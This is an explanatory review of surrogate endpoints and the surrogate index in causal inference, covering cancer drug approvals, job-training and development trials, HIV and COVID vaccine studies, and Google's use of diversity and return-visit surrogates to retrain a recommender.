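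Naci and colleagues counted a drug as prolonging life only if the difference in survival was statistically significant, so the other 55% of patients include some who took drugs whose trials were too small or too short to detect a real gain. They also did not count better quality of life as a benefit. However, when insurance records did not show which of several uses a patient was being treated for, they assigned the patient to a use with a survival benefit if there was one, which probably makes the drugs look somewhat better.

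*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* covers accelerated approvals from 1992 to 2022. Among uses that gained regular approval, the median time from accelerated to regular approval was 2.15 years if the confirmatory trial showed a survival benefit and 3.70 years if it did not. Drugs with less convincing evidence were therefore available under accelerated approval for longer. Faster confirmatory trials would shorten that period without delaying access to drugs that work.

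### Reporting standards

In 2024 an international group published two checklists for trials whose primary outcome is a surrogate, after surveying investigators, statisticians, regulators, patients and others from 30 countries. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) covers the protocol, the plan that investigators write before a trial begins, and adapts nine items from a general standard called SPIRIT. The companion CONSORT-Surrogate guideline covers the report of the results, with nine adapted items and two new ones.

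The checklists respond to calls for investigators to state that an endpoint is a surrogate, justify its use and discuss its limitations. They do not specify how to validate a surrogate or what R² is sufficient. They encourage investigators to record the outcome that matters to patients as a secondary outcome, even if the trial is too small to show an effect on it. Later researchers can then include the trial in a meta-analysis of the surrogate, and the data may reveal harms.

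Under one item, investigators should report whether they told participants that the trial used a surrogate endpoint. Manyara and colleagues could not find a published trial report that did this well, so they wrote an example by adapting a passage from a protocol.

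## Combining several short-term outcomes into a surrogate index

Cancer researchers can check a surrogate against a dozen earlier trials, but economists who evaluate job training schemes or smaller school classes rarely have that many comparable experiments. They do often have records that follow large numbers of people for years. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to use such records to predict each person's long-term outcome from several short-term outcomes and baseline traits. This prediction is the surrogate index. If certain assumptions hold, the treatment effect on the index equals the treatment effect on the long-term outcome.

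### Two datasets and three assumptions

The method combines an experimental dataset with an observational one:

| | Treatment Z | Surrogates S | Baseline traits X | Outcome Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental data | recorded | recorded | recorded | missing |
| Observational data | missing | recorded | recorded | recorded |

On a platform, the experimental data could come from a one-week A/B test. The observational data could be last year's logs, which record what users did in one week and how active they were six months later.

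No one in either dataset has a record of both treatment and outcome. To connect the two, the analyst needs three assumptions:

1. Unconfounded assignment: in the experiment, among people with the same baseline traits, who gets the treatment is unrelated to how they would fare with or without it. Randomisation guarantees this.
2. Surrogacy: once we know a person's surrogates and baseline traits, the treatment tells us nothing more about the outcome. This is Prentice's assumption, except that S can now be a long list of measurements.
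3. Comparability: people with the same surrogates and baseline traits have the same distribution of outcomes in both datasets.

Earlier work on surrogates also relied on comparability, but Athey and colleagues believe they were the first to state it formally. The assumption would fail for a platform if, after the observational data were collected, a new competitor made even its keenest users more likely to leave. The observational data must also include people with the same surrogate values and traits as those in the experiment, since otherwise the analyst has to extrapolate.

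### The estimator

The calculation has three steps. The analyst first uses the observational data to fit a model that predicts Y from S and X. Its prediction is the surrogate index:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

The analyst then uses the model to calculate the index for everyone in the experiment and subtracts the control group's average from the treatment group's.

To see why this works in a randomised experiment, take the average outcome in either arm:

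E[Y | Z = z] = E[ E(Y | S, X, Z = z) | Z = z ]

Surrogacy lets us drop Z from the inner average. Comparability then lets us replace that average with μ(S, X), which we estimated from data on other people. The result is E[μ(S, X) | Z = z], the average index in arm z.

If the model is a linear regression with weights γ₁ and γ₂ on two surrogates, the estimate reduces to

effect on Y = γ₁ × (effect on S₁) + γ₂ × (effect on S₂)

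Suppose a shop wants to know whether a new advertisement will increase purchases. In its (invented) records of earlier advertisements, a click raises the chance of a purchase by 2 percentage points among people who spend equally long on its website, and each extra minute on the website raises it by 1 point. In a short experiment, the new advertisement raises the share of people who click by 10 percentage points and the average time by 0.4 minutes. The estimated effect on purchases is 2 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.6 percentage points, or six extra purchases per 1,000 people.

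The index's weights replace an analyst's judgement about how much each short-term outcome matters. Without them, according to Athey and colleagues, researchers often play down outcomes that show no significant effect and weigh the rest informally.

The analyst can also do the calculation in reverse, by estimating how likely a person with given surrogates and traits is to have been in the treatment group. Athey and colleagues call this probability the surrogate score. People in the observational data then stand in for whichever group they resemble, treated or control. The two approaches estimate the same quantity, so a large gap between their results would suggest that one of the models fits badly.

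An index can be more precise than the outcome it predicts. Two people with the same surrogates and traits get the same prediction, even if one of them later loses a job through bad luck. Removing this random variation lowers the variance ω in the sample-size formula, but it leaves the effect τ unchanged only under surrogacy. If the treatment also affects the outcome in ways that the surrogates miss, the index leaves out part of the effect.

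### Why several surrogates are better than one

Schooling may raise wages by improving a child's mathematical, language and social skills. An economist who measures only mathematics misses any effect on wages that comes through the other two. Measuring all three might satisfy the surrogacy assumption. Several measurements can also help when each is a noisy measure of the same thing. A written and an oral exam together reveal more about a pupil's skills than either does alone, although some of the bias will remain.

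Using several surrogates also gives some protection against treatments that improve one measurement without improving the outcome. Athey and colleagues contrast an informative advertisement with clickbait. The informative advertisement makes people interested in a product, so they click the advertisement, spend time on the website and sometimes buy. Clickbait gets people to click without making them interested in the product.

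In the invented records, people who clicked also stayed on the website for four minutes longer than people who did not. An analyst who used clicks alone would therefore find that purchases were 2 + 4 × 1 = 6 percentage points more common among people who clicked. For the informative advertisement this does no harm, since 6 × 0.10 gives the same forecast of 0.6 points. Now suppose a clickbait advertisement also increases clicks by 10 points, but the extra visitors leave after 30 seconds, so average time rises by only 0.05 minutes:

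| | Forecast from clicks alone | Forecast from clicks and time | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative advertisement | +0.6 points | +0.6 points | +0.6 points |
| Clickbait | +0.6 points | +0.25 points | 0 |

Including time on the website removes more than half of the error. The rest remains because a click no longer indicates interest as it once did. People who clicked on the clickbait are less likely to buy than people in the old records who clicked and stayed equally long, so comparability fails. They are also less likely to buy than people in the control group who clicked and stayed equally long, so surrogacy fails too.

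Extra surrogates help with a hidden common cause only if they carry information about it. If the hidden cause is that some users have more leisure than others, adding likes and comments to a count of topics watched would help little.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

Athey and colleagues derived formulas for the error from each assumption. If surrogacy fails, the error is a weighted average of the treatment's remaining effect among people with the same surrogates and traits. When the treatment and control groups are equal in size, the weight at each surrogate value is 4ρ(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of people with that value who were treated. The error is therefore small if the treatment has little remaining effect, or if the surrogates almost perfectly predict who was treated.

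The slightly toxic drug from the discussion of Prentice's criteria shows how this works. It raised the share of patients with a good surrogate from 0.4 to 0.6 but lowered survival by 5 percentage points at every value of the surrogate, so the net gain in survival was 5 points. With both arms pooled, survival was 0.77 among patients with a good surrogate and 0.28 among the rest. If the observational data showed the same two rates, the index would forecast a gain of (0.77 − 0.28) × 0.2, or 9.8 points. Patients on the drug made up 60% of those with a good surrogate and 40% of the rest, so the weight is 0.96 in both groups. The formula gives an error of 0.96 × 5 = 4.8 points, which equals the difference between the forecast and the actual gain.

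If comparability fails, the error in the estimated treatment effect depends on how wrong the index is at each value of the surrogates and how much the treatment shifts people between those values. An index that is too high by the same amount for everyone doesn't affect the estimate, because the excess cancels when the analyst subtracts one group's average from the other's. Wrong weights can distort it, however. For example, if the observational data made a click look twice as valuable as it is, the part of the estimated effect that comes from clicks would double.

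When a treatment has a large effect on the surrogates, violations of surrogacy are therefore less harmful and violations of comparability are more harmful. The analyst relies less on the assumption that the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the surrogates, and more on the assumption that the historical relationship between the surrogates and the outcome also holds in the experiment.

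Athey and colleagues prove that these assumptions jointly have no testable implications in the two datasets, apart from the requirement that similar people appear in both. Testing surrogacy would require data on people whose treatment and long-term outcome are both known, and testing comparability would require long-term outcomes from the experiment. Even if both assumptions are false, the estimate is still the causal effect of the treatment on a weighted sum of short-term outcomes, but it may differ from the effect on the long-term outcome.

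Athey and colleagues therefore propose a public library of surrogate indices, where researchers would record which short-term outcomes had matched long-term results in past studies. If six quarters of employment and earnings records had matched the long-term results of many job training programmes, researchers could use them with more confidence to evaluate the next one.

### The California job training test

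Athey and colleagues based their own entry for the library on Greater Avenues for Independence (GAIN), a programme that helped Californian welfare recipients find work in the 1980s. A randomised trial ran in several counties, and researchers followed the participants for nine years. Athey and colleagues treated Riverside county as the experiment, with 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 controls, and hid its long-term outcomes. For the observational data, they used 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego and ignored which of them had been in the programme.

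The outcome was the average employment rate over all 36 quarters. In Riverside the programme raised it by 0.064, or 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.012. The surrogates were employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the first few quarters. For comparison, a naive estimate assumes that the average effect so far will last for the full nine years:

| Quarters of data used | Surrogate index (standard error) | Naive estimate (standard error) |
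|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.011 (0.003) | 0.049 (0.013) |
| 3 | 0.042 (0.004) | 0.104 (0.011) |
| 6 | 0.061 (0.006) | 0.117 (0.010) |
| 12 | 0.065 (0.007) | 0.108 (0.010) |
| 24 | 0.064 (0.009) | 0.085 (0.010) |
| 36 | 0.058 (0.009) | 0.064 (0.010) |

After six quarters, the index was very close to the nine-year result, while the naive estimate was almost twice as large. The programme's effect was strongest early on and then faded, and the index accounted for this because the records from the other counties showed how weakly early employment was related to employment years later. The index was also close on earnings, with an estimated gain of $239 a quarter after six quarters, against a benchmark of $249 and a naive estimate of $327.

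The index would also have given more precise estimates than waiting for the long-term outcome. The paper's abstract reports a 35% reduction in standard errors, but its employment estimates imply a larger one, from 0.012 for the benchmark to 0.006 for the index after six quarters.

A precise estimate was not necessarily accurate, however. The one-quarter index had the smallest standard error in the table and missed more than four-fifths of the effect. After three quarters, the 95% confidence interval ran from about 0.034 to 0.050, which excludes the benchmark. An evaluator in the 1980s could not have known that six quarters were enough and three were not. Small differences between the later estimates also mean little. According to Athey and colleagues, the index should reproduce the benchmark exactly with all 36 quarters, but their estimate is 0.058.

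Because the full data exist, they could test the assumptions directly. For surrogacy, they checked whether the programme still predicted long-term employment in Riverside after adjustment for the surrogates. A difference of 0.052 remained when the surrogates covered one quarter (t = 5.4), 0.024 when they covered three (t = 2.6), and 0.004 when they covered six (t = 0.5). In each case, the index estimate plus the remaining difference is between 0.063 and 0.066, so failures of surrogacy explain almost all of the effect that the early indices missed. The six-quarter result is consistent with surrogacy but does not establish it, because the confidence interval for the remaining difference extends to about 0.02, nearly a third of the total effect.

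Comparability failed the test because, after adjustment for six quarters of surrogates and baseline traits, long-term employment was 1.1 percentage points lower in Riverside than in the other counties (t = −3.0). Riverside urged people to take any job they could find, while the other counties put more emphasis on training, and the counties' participants differed in work history and ethnic background. The index still came close to the right answer, probably because the test detects a difference in level, which cancels when treatment is compared with control. The test provides little evidence about whether the weights were wrong.

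Without the assumptions, the data provide almost no information about the long-term effect. Athey and colleagues calculated how far it could lie from the estimate, given only that employment rates lie between 0 and 1. With six quarters of surrogates but no surrogacy assumption, the effect could be anywhere from −0.186 to 0.124. With surrogacy but no comparability, the range is −0.076 to 0.194.

### Nine long trials in development economics

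Success in a single programme could be luck. In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) repeated the exercise with nine randomised trials that followed people for 5 to 20 years. The treatments included cash transfers in Colombia and Mexico, grants to small businesses in Sri Lanka, deworming tablets and school uniforms in Kenya, and psychotherapy for depressed mothers in Pakistan. For each outcome, they compared the trial's own estimate with one from a surrogate index.

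They trained the index on each trial's control group, so the people whose data determined the weights came from the same places and years as the people in the experiment. This should keep violations of comparability small. Comparability would be harder to achieve with outside records.

The index underestimated the true effects on average. Across ten versions (five prediction methods, each with and without baseline traits), the average bias ranged from −0.049 to −0.069 standard deviations of the outcome. The true effects averaged 0.105, so the index captured only about half of the benefit. The bias was negative in every version, but it was not statistically significant in three of them, and nine trials are too few to estimate the shortfall precisely.

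Bernard and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the surveys missed some of the ways in which the treatments worked. For example, deworming might raise adult income through both schooling and social skills, and an index that includes only schooling would count only part of the gain. The bias is negative whenever the missed effects point in the same direction as the recorded ones. The other is that noisy survey answers could also bias the estimate downward, just as a single cholesterol reading understates how much of a drug's benefit comes from lower cholesterol.

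Their other explanation, that prediction methods pull everyone's forecast towards the average, is less convincing because a perfectly correct index would do this too. Outcomes depend partly on luck, which no index should predict, so predictions always vary less than outcomes. Some methods also shrink the weights, but ordinary linear regression does not, and it had about the same bias as the rest.

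Bernard and colleagues also report that the index underestimated larger true effects by more. On average, an extra 0.1 in a trial's estimate went with only an extra 0.03 in the index estimate. Chance errors in the trials' own estimates would also flatten this relation. To rule that out, they plotted the gap between the two estimates against the trial estimate, but the slope of that plot always equals the slope of the original relation minus one, so it adds no information. The average bias is better evidence, since chance errors should not raise or lower it systematically.

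How well the index predicted individual outcomes made no detectable difference to the bias in its estimated treatment effects, even though the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes ranged from 0.02 to 0.92. Much of what predicts a person's income has nothing to do with the treatment. A platform that chooses its index by how well it predicts which users will stay could therefore be using the wrong criterion.

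The bias was smaller for simple treatments such as cash or tablets (−0.016) than for those with several components (−0.093), as one would expect if complex programmes work in more ways, but the difference was not significant. There was also no clear evidence that the bias grows with the number of years between surrogate and outcome.

Bernard and colleagues suggest treating a surrogate index estimate as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect, which is too generous for a single study. For their preferred method, the bias had a mean of −0.050 and a standard deviation of 0.089, so if it is roughly normally distributed, about three estimates in ten would be too high. A treatment with an unmeasured harm would be especially likely to produce an overestimate. The nine trials may also make the method look better than it is, because researchers tend to follow up many years later on programmes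 that worked in the short term. However, the index again gave much smaller standard errors, on average 52% of those from the trials, so someone choosing among many small experiments might accept some bias to get more precise estimates.

### Correcting for hidden common causes

The method failed on data from another job training programme, Job Corps. The programme trains disadvantaged young Americans, and a large randomised trial measured its effects. Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, split the trial's participants at random into two halves. They hid the long-term outcome in one half and the treatment in the other, so comparability held by design. The surrogates were earnings and employment in the second and third years, and the long-term outcome was weekly earnings in the fourth.

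| Method | Effect on weekly earnings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Trial itself | $15.30 | 5.49 |
| Standard surrogate index | $7.05 | 3.70 |
| Hung and Chen's method | $16.43 | 7.92 |

The estimate from the standard index was less than half of the actual effect, even though the index used two years of data to predict the following year. A direct test rejected surrogacy because people assigned to the programme still earned $8.60 a week more than controls with the same surrogates and traits (p = 0.045).

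Hung and Chen attribute the index's error to hidden differences in ability. Trainees give up some earnings while they study and earn more later as a result. But in the observational data, people with low early earnings often have less ability and also earn less later. The index therefore predicts lower later earnings for trainees based on their low early earnings.

Their method corrects for ability using two background variables related to it: whether a person held a high-school equivalency certificate and whether English was the person's first language. The analyst looks for a function of the surrogates, traits and certificate whose average equals average earnings in every group of people with the same surrogates, traits and first language. Under the method's assumptions, using this function instead of predicting earnings from the surrogates alone separates the effect of the surrogates from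 that of ability.

The method relies on demanding assumptions. Among people with the same ability, traits and surrogate outcomes, first language must be unrelated to fourth-year earnings. Among people with the same ability and traits, the certificate must be unrelated to the surrogates. Either assumption could fail, because employers may prefer native speakers or people with certificates, whatever their ability. The method also assumes that the programme affects fourth-year earnings only through the surrogates, which could easily be false if new skills take until the fourth year to raise pay.

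The estimate of $16.43 is very close to the trial's result, but its 95% confidence interval, about $1 to $32, also includes the standard index's estimate. Its standard error is also larger than the trial's, which removes one of the main reasons to use an index.

Job Corps also complicates the idea of a library of surrogate indices, because an evaluator who looked up "job training" would need to know which kind of programme the index came from. Early employment captured nearly all of the programme's effect in Riverside, which pushed people into work at once, but early earnings captured less than half of the effect in Job Corps, which asked people to study first.

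### Using the index when surrogacy is uncertain

When a study records the long-term outcome for only some participants, the analyst can compare an estimate that assumes surrogacy with one that does not. Liu, Levis and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy*, did this with a trial of 2,139 adults with HIV, which compared the drug zidovudine with three other treatments. The outcome was the number of CD4 cells per cubic millimetre of blood at week 96, which was missing for 37% of participants, and the surrogate was the same count at week 20.

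The estimated increase in the count from the other treatments was 62.1 cells (standard error 9.2) without the surrogacy assumption and 31.5 cells (standard error 3.9) with it. The assumption more than halved the standard error, but it also roughly halved the estimated effect. Among participants with the same week-20 count and baseline traits, those on the other treatments still had about 37 more cells at week 96. Even an early measurement of the outcome itself can therefore miss half of a treatment's later effect on that outcome.

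To decide how far to rely on the assumption, Liu and colleagues estimate the likely squared error of each answer:

estimated squared error = (gap from the safe estimate)² − (part of the gap expected by chance) + variance

The procedure sets the difference between the first two terms to zero if it is negative. In this trial the gap is about 31 cells, and its square is more than 900. Assuming surrogacy reduces the variance by only about 70, which isn't enough to justify the likely bias. The procedure can also mix the two estimates, and it gave the surrogacy-based one a weight of 8%. The combined estimate was 59.6 cells, and its confidence interval was slightly wider than that of the safe estimate. The procedure therefore avoided relying heavily on an estimate that was probably biased, but it didn't improve precision in this trial.

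The method works least well when the surrogacy assumption is moderately wrong. In simulations with 1,000 people, the bias in this case was large enough to matter but too small to detect reliably, and the confidence intervals contained the true effect less often than they should have. With 20,000 people, the problem disappeared. A platform can easily run an experiment that large, but it would have to follow some of the users until their long-term outcome is known.

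### Testing an index across trials

Medical researchers have begun to use the surrogate index without assuming surrogacy or comparability. Stijven and Gilbert (2026), in *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices*, treat the index as a candidate surrogate and measure how closely treatment effects on the index track effects on the outcome across trials. The usual regression across trials can handle only one or a few surrogates, because each trial contributes a single data point. An index combines many measurements into one number, and the analyst can learn its weights from thousands of patients. If surrogacy and comparability held exactly, treatment effects on the index would match effects on the outcome in every trial. If they hold only roughly, the association across trials shows how useful the index still is.

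They applied this to COVID-19 vaccine trials by Moderna, AstraZeneca, Janssen, Novavax and Sanofi. Sanofi's trial tested a different vaccine in each of its two stages, so the five trials gave six comparisons, all among people who had never been infected. The outcome was symptomatic infection within about 80 days of an antibody test. The index predicted this outcome from antibody level, age, sex, body mass index and risk of severe disease.

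| Antibody measure | Trial-level correlation, antibody alone (95% interval) | Trial-level correlation, index (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Binding antibodies | 0.33 (−0.37 to 0.83) | 0.34 (−0.46 to 0.85) |
| Neutralising antibodies, original strain | 0.47 (−0.28 to 0.79) | 0.56 (−0.34 to 0.83) |
| Neutralising antibodies, adjusted for circulating strains | 0.77 (0.12 to 0.91) | 0.88 (0.34 to 0.95) |

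The index did at least as well as the antibody level in each case, but the intervals overlap so much that this could be due to chance. The index's weights also came from the same six comparisons used to test it, which may favour the index. Improving the antibody measure seems to have mattered more than combining it with other variables. Adjusting the antibody level for the strains in circulation raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.77, whereas turning the adjusted level into an index added only another 0.11.

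Stijven and Gilbert also examined whether larger trials or more trials would reduce the uncertainty. When they cut the sampling variance within each trial to a quarter, as if the trials had been four times as large, the interval for the best index still ran from 0.43 to 0.93. When they instead copied each trial three times, to imitate a set of 24, it narrowed to between 0.78 and 0.93. Vaccine researchers may never have 24 comparable trials, but large platforms run thousands of experiments, so they can use past experiments to test an index in this way or to learn its weights.

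## Diversity, repeat consumption and return visits in Google's 2022 study

Analysts use a surrogate index to judge finished product changes, but surrogates can also shape what a recommender learns to show. In *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022), all at Google, looked for early behaviours that distinguish the occasional users who later become frequent visitors. They then retrained a live recommender to encourage two of these behaviours. Their data came from an unnamed platform with billions of users, which Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, describe as a large online video streaming service.

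A recommender of this kind learns from a reward, a number that records how much a user got out of a recommendation. Ideally the reward would reflect whether the user visits more often some months later. But few users change their habits in that time, and a single recommendation has very little influence on whether they do. Wang and colleagues therefore wanted a surrogate that responds more clearly to recommendations than later visits do. Encouraging the surrogate must also lead to more visits, a causal claim that prediction alone cannot establish.

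### How the study measures behaviour

To measure diversity, the researchers needed a list of topics. They counted how often the same user consumed two items one after the other, used the counts to place related items close together in a mathematical space, and grouped the items into 10,000 clusters, which served as the topics. Each item belongs to its three nearest clusters.

Let n be the number of items a user consumed in some period, counting repeats. Let C be the number of different topics among them, and pᵢ the share of topic i. The study has three measures of diversity:

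- ratio diversity = C / n
- entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ
- evenness = entropy − ln C

Entropy grows with the number of topics and with how evenly a user divides their consumption among them. Two equally common topics give an entropy of 0.69, and five give 1.61. Evenness removes the effect of the number of topics. It is 0 when all the user's topics are equally common, however many there are, and negative otherwise. Wang and colleagues call evenness KL-divergence diversity, because it is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between the user's distribution over topics and an even one.

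To see how the measures can disagree, suppose that each item has only one topic, and that a user has consumed ten items, five from each of two topics. The user then consumes an eleventh:

| Items consumed | Ratio diversity | Entropy | Evenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten items, split 5 and 5 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0 |
| One more, from a third topic (5, 5 and 1) | 0.27 | 0.93 | −0.16 |
| One more, from a familiar topic (6 and 5) | 0.18 | 0.69 | −0.004 |

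After the user consumes an item from a third topic, their consumption is more diverse according to ratio diversity and entropy. It is also less even, because the new topic has a much smaller share than the other two.

Repeat consumption is the share of consumed items that the user had consumed before. For example, a user who consumes seven items, including one three times and another twice, has three repeats and a score of 3/7, or 0.43.

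High-quality consumption is the share of items the user consumed for longer than a set time or completed beyond a set percentage. The persistent topic ratio is the share of a user's topics from which the user consumed more than a set number of items. It is meant to exclude passing interests, such as a topic someone looks up once for a relative. Google did not publish these thresholds.

The last metric is the average time between consecutive high-quality consumptions from the same page. The researchers calculated it for the homepage, the search page and the page where people consume an item.

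### What changed as occasional users became frequent ones

The researchers divided 20 weeks of logs into ten fortnights. They classed users as low-frequency if, for at least two fortnights, they visited on fewer than a set number of days per fortnight, and as high-frequency if they visited on more than another set number of days for at least two fortnights. They did not disclose these cut-offs either. Of 2 million users who were low-frequency at the start, about 2.3% (about 46,000) were high-frequency at the end.

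Users who became frequent visitors usually did so slowly. Over a longer period of 40 weeks, they took 15.3 weeks on average, with a median of 14. Some took less than a month, while others visited more often for a while, dropped back and then increased their visits again.

| Metric | Trend among users who became frequent |
|---|---|
| Number of topics | rose |
| Entropy | rose |
| Ratio diversity | fell |
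| Evenness | fell |
| Repeat consumption | rose |
| High-quality consumption | rose from under 20% to 46.0% |
| Persistent topic ratio | rose from 15.3% to 46.9% |
| Time between visits to each page | fell |

The same analysis of another five-month period gave consistent results. Wang and colleagues conclude that as people visit more often, they explore a wider range of topics and develop a more concentrated interest in some of them. The large rise in repeat consumption surprised the researchers, but they thought it fitted this account.

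There is a simpler explanation for much of the pattern, which is that all these users were consuming more. Consider an invented user who consumes 4 items in the first fortnight and 20 in the last:

| | First fortnight | Last fortnight |
|---|---|---|
| Items from each topic | 2, 1, 1 | 10, 4, 2, 2, 1, 1 |
| Entropy | 1.04 | 1.43 |
| Ratio diversity | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Evenness | −0.06 | −0.36 |
| Topics with more than three items | 0 of 3 | 2 of 6 |

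This user shows every diversity trend in the study, and their persistent topic ratio also rises, but their tastes may not have changed. Someone who always preferred topics in the proportions of the last two weeks, and happened to consume only four items, would quite likely end up with a split such as 2, 1 and 1.

More frequent visits can also raise repeat consumption. Suppose someone plays a favourite music video and one new video at every visit. With two visits in a fortnight, one of the four plays is a repeat, or 25%. With ten visits, nine of the 20 are, or 45%. The habit is the same in both cases, so the extra visits cause the rise in repeat consumption, whereas a useful surrogate has to cause more frequent visits or at least come before them. The rise in high-quality consumption is harder to explain this way, because watching more videos does not by itself make people finish a larger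 share of them.

### Choosing surrogates by prediction

The next step avoids part of this problem because it uses only behaviour from before visits increased. The researchers trained a model to predict which users who were low-frequency in the second fortnight would be high-frequency at the end of the 20 weeks. Its inputs were each user's metrics in the second fortnight and the change in those metrics since the first.

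The model was a random forest, which averaged the predictions of 200 decision trees. Each tree sorted users by asking up to five yes-or-no questions about their metrics. On users held back from training, the model had an AUC of 0.691. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen user who became frequent higher than a randomly chosen user who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

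Wang and colleagues call this result "quite impressive", given how far ahead the model had to predict, but it is still too weak to identify which individual users will become frequent. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, about 6% of the highest-scoring tenth of users would become frequent, compared with 2.3% of all users. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, a Pinterest study by Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), reports a comparable AUC of 0.65 to 0.70 for a similar task.

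Some of the model's success came from differences in how active users already were. Two low-frequency visitors can differ greatly in how many items they consume per visit. To account for this, the researchers divided users into six groups of about equal size by the number of items they had consumed in the first two weeks. Within these groups the AUC ranged from 0.57 to 0.63 and was 0.61 overall, which made the model's advantage over guessing about two-fifths smaller than it was without the grouping.

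To choose surrogates, they looked at how much each input contributed to the model's ability to separate the two kinds of user. These importance scores add up to 1 across 20 inputs, so the average input scores 0.05. The table gives the averages over the six groups:

| Behaviour | Level in second fortnight | Change since first fortnight | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between homepage visits | 0.130 | 0.072 | 0.202 |
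| Entropy | 0.068 | 0.058 | 0.126 |
| Evenness | 0.058 | 0.062 | 0.120 |
| Time between visits to the consumption page | 0.055 | 0.047 | 0.102 |
| High-quality consumption | 0.045 | 0.051 | 0.096 |
| Time between visits to the search page | 0.051 | 0.042 | 0.093 |
| Repeat consumption | 0.029 | 0.052 | 0.081 |
| Ratio diversity | 0.035 | 0.044 | 0.079 |
| Persistent topic ratio | 0.029 | 0.046 | 0.075 |

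The researchers chose entropy and the time between homepage visits, saying that both were consistently among the top predictors. The results clearly support the choice of time between visits, which ranked first in all six groups. Support for entropy is much weaker, as its level scored 0.100 in the second-least active group but only 0.041 in the most active one, below the average input's score. The rankings below first place also seem unstable, because the study's summary and its full results list different top fives for the two most active groups.

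Importance scores also have no sign, so they show that entropy helped the model separate the two groups, but not whether users with higher entropy were more or less likely to become frequent users. To determine the direction, the researchers relied on the earlier comparison over time, in which entropy and consumption rose together.

The researchers' live tests covered only entropy and homepage visits. They did not train a recommender on repeat consumption, high-quality consumption or persistent topics. Later descriptions of the study often blur this distinction. Maystre and colleagues, for instance, list five surrogates and report that training on "these metrics" improved some long-term outcomes. The confusion comes partly from the study's conclusion, which lists repeat consumption and persistent topics among the predictive behaviours and then describes live tests of "those behavior patterns".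 The study found that repeat consumption was associated with more frequent visits, but it did not test what would happen if a recommender encouraged it.

### How the surrogates changed the reward

The recommender learns with an algorithm called REINFORCE. A neural network summarises a user's history and assigns each item in the catalogue a probability of being recommended. During training, the algorithm goes through logs of past recommendations. For each item that a user consumed, it adjusts the network to make that item more likely in similar circumstances, with a strength proportional to

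(π / β) × R

Here R is the reward, which includes the item's value to the user and the value of what the user consumed afterwards, with later items given less weight. The network in training recommends the item with probability π, and the older system that produced the logs recommended it with probability β. Dividing by β corrects for the older system showing some items far more often than others.

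The first surrogate changes the reward according to what the item does to the user's entropy:

new reward = R × exp(5 × change in entropy)

The change in entropy compares the user's last two weeks of consumption with and without the item. The researchers chose the factor of 5 and found that it worked well without much tuning. With one topic per item, the formula gives these multipliers:

| Consumed so far | Next item | Change in entropy | Reward multiplied by |
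|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | from a new topic | +0.242 | 3.35 |
| 5 and 5 | from a familiar topic | −0.004 | 0.98 |
| 8 and 2 | from the less common topic | +0.086 | 1.53 |
| 8 and 2 | from the more common topic | −0.026 | 0.88 |
| 50 and 50 | from a new topic | +0.049 | 1.28 |
| 1 item | from a new topic | +0.693 | 32 |

The reward thus favours new topics and, to a lesser degree, familiar topics that the user has neglected. The effect is much smaller for users who have consumed more. An item from a new topic can count up to 32 times as much as before if it is the user's second of the fortnight, 3.35 times as much after ten items, and 1.28 times as much after a hundred.

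If the user ignores an item, its reward is zero, and multiplying it still gives zero. The researchers multiplied the reward instead of adding a bonus so that the recommender would gain nothing by showing unfamiliar topics that nobody wants. *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study by much of the same team, explains that a fixed bonus would raise the reward by the same amount for an item that the user barely liked as for one that the user loved.

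A company that decided to reward diversity could train its recommender either to introduce new topics or to avoid them, depending on how it measures diversity. Evenness was almost as useful to the prediction model as entropy, but replacing entropy with evenness in the same formula would multiply the reward for the first item in the table by 0.44 instead of 3.35. Prostate cancer researchers faced a similar choice between two measures of PSA, because its level explained about half of a treatment's effect and its slope explained almost none.

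The second surrogate uses return visits to the homepage:

new reward = R × (1 + 10 × I)

I is 1 if the user consumes the item and then returns to the homepage for another high-quality consumption within a set time, and 0 otherwise. An item that precedes a quick return therefore counts 11 times as much as before. The researchers tried 5, 10 and 20 in this formula, and 10 worked best.

The formula gives an item the larger reward when the user returns, whether or not the item had anything to do with the return. If someone opens the platform every morning out of habit, almost everything they consume gets the larger reward. Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025), in *Save, Revisit, Retain*, raise the same problem with a Pinterest surrogate based on people returning to items they had saved. Users who returned to saved items sooner were active on more days over the following month, but this may only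 mean that active users come back sooner.

### The live experiments

Wang and colleagues A/B tested each new reward against the original recommender. With the entropy reward, users consumed items from more topics, and the difference from the control group grew during the experiment. The platform's main measure of how much users enjoy it also improved significantly, as did a proxy for how often they will visit in the long term. These gains grew over time as well, which the researchers attribute to users continuing to discover new topics.

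With the homepage reward, users visited the homepage significantly more often and had more satisfying consumptions. Their overall visiting frequency also rose, mainly because of users who had visited infrequently before the experiment. This is encouraging because the researchers had chosen the surrogate by studying such users.

Randomisation makes these results much stronger evidence than the log data. Users with more leisure were equally likely to get either version of the recommender, so leisure cannot explain why one group visited more. We can be confident that the new rewards caused the improvements, at least in the measures the researchers used and while the experiments ran.

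The improvements may also be smaller than such a reward could produce. In the 2021 study, a recommender of the same type picked a few hundred candidates from 10 million items, and a separate system then ranked them together with candidates from other sources. If the 2022 experiments used the same setup, the new rewards influenced only some of what people saw.

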